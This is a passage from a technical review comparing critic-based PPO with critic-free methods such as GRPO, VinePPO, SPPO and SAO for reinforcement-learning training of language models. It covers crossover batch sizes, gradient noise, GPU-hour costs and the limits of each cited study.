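| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

With small batches, PPO led GRPO by up to 2.7 points in maths and 5.9 points on terminal tasks. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO matched the PPO runs that relied lightly on the critic, and in maths it beat the run that relied heavily on the critic.

Results on the control tasks suggest that GRPO needs larger batches when episodes are longer. On the pendulum task with α = 0.1, GRPO took the lead at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200.

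### The crossover batch size

Wei and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off between bias and variance. A training batch gives an estimate of the true policy gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. Part of the error is random noise, which shrinks as the batch grows. The critic reduces this noise, but its mistakes can bias the estimate, and a larger batch does not remove that bias.

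They describe each method with two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so c = 1 means that the two point the same way. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from one trajectory divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B trajectories, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

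The formula considers only direction because common optimizers, such as AdamW, largely ignore the gradient's overall size. If PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise scale, and leads when batches are small, GRPO overtakes it at

$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - q\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{q - 1},$$

where q is GRPO's alignment divided by PPO's, squared.

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400. Then q is (1/0.8)² = 1.5625, and the crossover is at (400 − 1.5625 × 100)/(1.5625 − 1) ≈ 433 trajectories.

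| Trajectories per update | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Relying less on the critic moves the crossover to larger batches. If PPO's alignment rises to 0.95 and its noise scale to 200, GRPO needs about 1,650 trajectories to match PPO. Noisier tasks also raise the crossover. Doubling both noise scales in the original example doubles it to about 867.

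This formula compares the methods at an equal number of trajectories, so it ignores the critic's computation. If each PPO trajectory takes k times as much computation, PPO can process only B/k trajectories with the computation GRPO uses for B. Multiplying PPO's noise scale by k in the formula gives the crossover at equal computation. In the original example, the crossover falls from 433 to 378 trajectories for k = 1.2, and to 294 for k = 1.5. PPO can therefore still be better with small batches, but over a narrower range of batch sizes.

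On the control tasks, the cosine formula fitted the measurements well, with a median error of 0.003 for the cheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. GRPO's noise scale for the cheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. The expected trade-off did not always hold, as PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons with GRPO on the cheetah task.

Wei and colleagues did not use these measurements to predict crossovers for language models. The explanation fits those runs' scores, but a developer can't yet use the formula to choose a batch size. The formula also describes only a single update. Over a whole run, PPO and GRPO produce different policies and so train on different data.

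### GPU-hours for the same score

On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and a batch size of 128 scored 33.8%. GRPO needed a batch size of 512 to reach a similar score, 32.9%. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO took 91 H100 GPU-hours and GRPO took 342. Both runs made 200 updates, so PPO used 25,600 trajectories and GRPO used 102,400. Generation takes about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours on these tasks, so generating a quarter as many trajectories saves much more GPU time than training a critic adds.

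The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO terminal runs shared. Adding all 50 to this one run brings PPO to about 141 GPU-hours, and GRPO still used 2.4 times as many. In maths, pretraining the critic took only about 0.5 GPU-hours.

The small-batch result therefore survives on the test benchmarks, but it is weaker on 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks:

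| Run | GPU-hours, with pretraining | Test benchmarks | Held-out training-type tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, α = 0.5, B = 128 | 141 | 33.8% | 56.1% |
| GRPO, B = 128 | About 86, scaled from B = 512 | 29.1% | 52.7% |
| GRPO, B = 512 | 342 | 32.9% | 61.5% |

On the held-out tasks, GRPO with 512 trajectories per update scored 5.4 points higher than PPO with 128. Interpolating between the two GRPO runs suggests that GRPO could match PPO's 56.1% with about 220 trajectories per update, using about 146 GPU-hours compared with PPO's 141. PPO with α = 1.5 scored 58.1%, which GRPO would need about 200 GPU-hours to match. The fourfold difference in GPU-hours is therefore specific to the two test benchmarks.

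At a batch size of 2,048, all three methods scored within 0.6 points of each other on the test benchmarks. GRPO needed 18 to 29% less compute than PPO, which means PPO used 1.22 to 1.41 times as much. Generation's 80% share implies a ratio of only about 1.2. The actual ratio may be higher because GRPO skips the update for groups with identical rewards, while PPO's critic trains on every trajectory.

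However, comparing the two methods at the same large batch size can miss an option that uses less compute. PPO with α = 1.5 scored 38.8% at a batch size of 512, about the same as GRPO's 38.9% at 2,048. If GPU time grows in proportion to batch size, that PPO run took roughly 360 to 480 GPU-hours, plus 50 for pretraining, and the GRPO run took about 1,370. The result again differs on the held-out tasks, where that PPO run scored 62.3% and the GRPO run scored 70.8%.

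In maths, the critic had no clear benefit at the highest scores. GRPO with 1,024 trajectories per update had the best average and used less compute than any run with 4,096.

These comparisons have several weaknesses:

- The GPU-hours are estimates for an efficient system. For terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues assumed that every run generated 1,583 tokens per second per GPU, the best speed in a replay of 192 trajectories. They left out idle time, so the estimate would miss any slowdown from the critic's memory use. They also left out the CPU time of the sandboxes, which grows with the number of trajectories and would add more to GRPO's cost.
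- Each terminal setting had only one training run. The standard errors, mostly below 1 point, cover repeated tests of the same trained model and not the variation between training runs.
- The critic saw information that the policy did not. In maths, this was the reference answer and a solution. In the terminal tasks, it was the grading tests and the target state. Hiding the extra information in maths changed the average test score by at most 0.3 points, but there was no such check on terminal tasks.
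- Every run had a fixed number of updates. A GRPO run with 128 trajectories and 800 updates would cost about as much as the 342-hour run, and might score higher or lower. The cheapest way for GRPO to reach PPO's score is therefore unknown.

### Slower steps, faster learning

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) shows the opposite trade-off. It replaces the critic's predictions with extra samples, which makes each training step slower. At each reasoning step in a response, the policy generates nine alternative continuations, and their average reward is the predicted value. The policy doesn't train on these continuations.

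For a response with 10 reasoning steps, VinePPO's nine continuations per step add about as much text as 45 full responses, if each continuation is half as long as a full response. Generating them in batches offset much of the extra time, but VinePPO's training steps still took up to 5 times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one.

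| Policy | Steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | Time to reach it | Implied average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less | 3.0 times PPO's |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less | 1.9 times PPO's |

Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO well for this test, searching over the KL coefficient, batch size, minibatch size, λ and number of training passes, then gave VinePPO the same settings. Both methods used the same hardware and number of training trajectories. Only the source of the value estimates differed, so this is good evidence that a critic-free method can reach a given score sooner than PPO.

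The timing comparison covers only VinePPO and PPO, so it doesn't show that GRPO or RLOO would also be faster. GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage, whereas VinePPO gives each reasoning step its own, and VinePPO scored higher than both after an equal number of training trajectories. The responses were also fairly short. For reasoning responses of 10,000 tokens or more, generating nine continuations from every step could take far more compute than a critic.

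The experiment also suggests that PPO learned slowly because its critic was poor at comparing possible next steps. When Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the critic five to choose from, it picked the best one little more often than chance for most of the training run. Yet it was well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70 to 90% of the variance in returns.

### One response per prompt

A critic can also save time by making groups unnecessary. In SPPO (Sequence-Level PPO), the critic takes only the prompt as input and predicts how likely the policy is to solve it. The advantage is the reward minus that prediction, and it is the same for every token in the response. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SPPO* that the method matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast. With a 7-billion-parameter policy on four H100 GPUs, SPPO reached its own best average of about 58% on five maths benchmarks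 in roughly 22 hours.

The speed-up compares time to a fixed score on the same GPUs and in the same framework, verl. But the methods used very different amounts of data per step:

| Method, 7B policy | Prompts per step | Responses per prompt | Trajectories per step | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 512 | 1 | 512 | 56.4% |
| SPPO | 512 | 1 | 512 | 58.1% |
| RLOO | 512 | 5 | 2,560 | 57.0% |
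| GRPO | 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 57.4% |

With eight times as many trajectories and no spare generation capacity, a GRPO step would take 4 to 8 times as long as an SPPO step, depending on how much work SPPO's critic adds. The larger batch alone could therefore produce a 5.9-fold difference if both methods needed about the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues did not test GRPO with 64 prompts and eight responses each, which would have matched SPPO's number of trajectories. Their result shows that one response per prompt can be enough with a suitable critic, but not that GRPO is 5.9 times slower at the same batch size.

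PPO does not seem to have been well tuned here. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, it scored 44.1% on average, below the model's 45.0% before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues stopped the run halfway because its scores were falling. They attribute the failure to token-by-token value prediction, but PPO worked in similar maths tests by Wei and colleagues and by Kazemnejad and colleagues, so poor settings could also explain it.

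### Single-rollout asynchronous training

Groups cause a further problem in asynchronous training, because the early responses in a group grow stale before the slowest one finishes. Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), by Hou and colleagues, trains on each trajectory separately and uses a critic for the baseline.

When both methods used the same masking rule and 128 trajectories per step, SAO scored 3.8 to 4.3 points higher than GRPO on four maths benchmarks and 2.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified. The two methods were close for roughly the first 400 steps, and SAO pulled ahead later.

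Hou and colleagues report no GPU-hours, so this comparison doesn't measure training time. SAO updates its critic twice per batch and needs an extensively pretrained critic to start with. The higher scores could justify that computation, but only a timed comparison could show whether they do.

They also tested VAPO, a 2025 version of PPO for long reasoning that introduced the length-dependent λ in the formula above. VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps and scored 91.3% on AIME 2025, compared with SAO's 97.3%. But it ran without SAO's masking rule, and ordinary GRPO also collapsed without that rule, so VAPO's failure is weak evidence against its critic. Wei and colleagues point out that VAPO's original results, like SAO's, come from a single batch size (512 for VAPO), so they don't show whether the advantage over GRPO would hold at others.

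Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the missing timings in *Li²SAO*. They built LiSAO, a version of SAO without critic pretraining, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight A800 GPUs. Their improved version, Li²SAO, starts with eight responses per prompt, as GRPO does, while the critic learns, then switches to one after about 140 steps. All three methods trained for 500 steps with 128 trajectories per step. The scores are averages over three years of AIME problems.

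| Method | Maths, hours | Maths, score | Tool use, hours | Tool use, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, faster GPU split | 36.4 | 63.6% | 39.6 | 61.8% |
| LiSAO | 31.8 | 61.9% | 35.5 | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 28.9 | 67.0% | 33.1 | 64.6% |

Both methods with a critic finished sooner than GRPO. GRPO's times are for two GPUs used for training and six for generation. With four of each, the split the other two methods used, GRPO took 51.5 hours in maths and 48.7 with tools. Generation was evidently the bottleneck, so the critic could train on GPUs that would otherwise have been idle.

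Bai and colleagues attribute GRPO's longer times to waiting for complete groups. In maths, GRPO's responses also ended up the longest, which would have slowed it down even without groups. Response length can't explain the tool-use result, where LiSAO's responses became the longest.

Li²SAO reached a higher score than GRPO in less time on both tasks, and its runs were 1.26 and 1.20 times as fast. LiSAO did so only on the task with tools, and it trailed GRPO early in both runs because its critic started out inaccurate. At step 200 in maths, it was 11.1 points behind.

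However, the methods differed in more than the critic. GRPO used ordinary clipping, while LiSAO and Li²SAO used the masking rule that had added 9 points to GRPO's score in the experiments by Hou and colleagues. The three AIME tests also contain only 90 problems in total, so gaps of 1 to 3 points are uncertain.

### What each study held fixed

None of these studies compared scores after giving every method the same amount of time. The table also includes three comparisons from earlier sections.

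| Study | Score | Steps or updates | Trajectories | Time or compute | Was PPO well tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, PPO and GRPO | Matched across batch sizes | Fixed | Fixed at each batch size | Estimated | Moderately, with a pretrained critic |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues, VinePPO and PPO | Fixed at PPO's best | Varied | Same number per question, extra continuations not counted | Measured | Yes, after an extensive search |
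| Wang and colleagues, SPPO and GRPO | Fixed at GRPO's best | Varied | 512 per step for SPPO, 4,096 for GRPO | Measured | Probably not |
| Hou and colleagues, SAO and GRPO | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | Not reported | No ordinary PPO run, and VAPO lacked the masking rule |
| Bai and colleagues, LiSAO, Li²SAO and GRPO | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | Measured | No ordinary PPO run |
| Li and colleagues, ReMax and PPO | Similar at the end | Varied | One epoch each | Measured | Unclear, same learning rate as ReMax |
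| *Unlocking the Critic*, RFPO and PPO | Similar at the end | Fixed | Fixed | Measured | Stable, but it improved little |
| Liang and colleagues, PPO, SAPO, GRPO and RLOO | Varied | Fixed | Fixed | Measured for PPO and SAPO | Yes, judging by its high scores |
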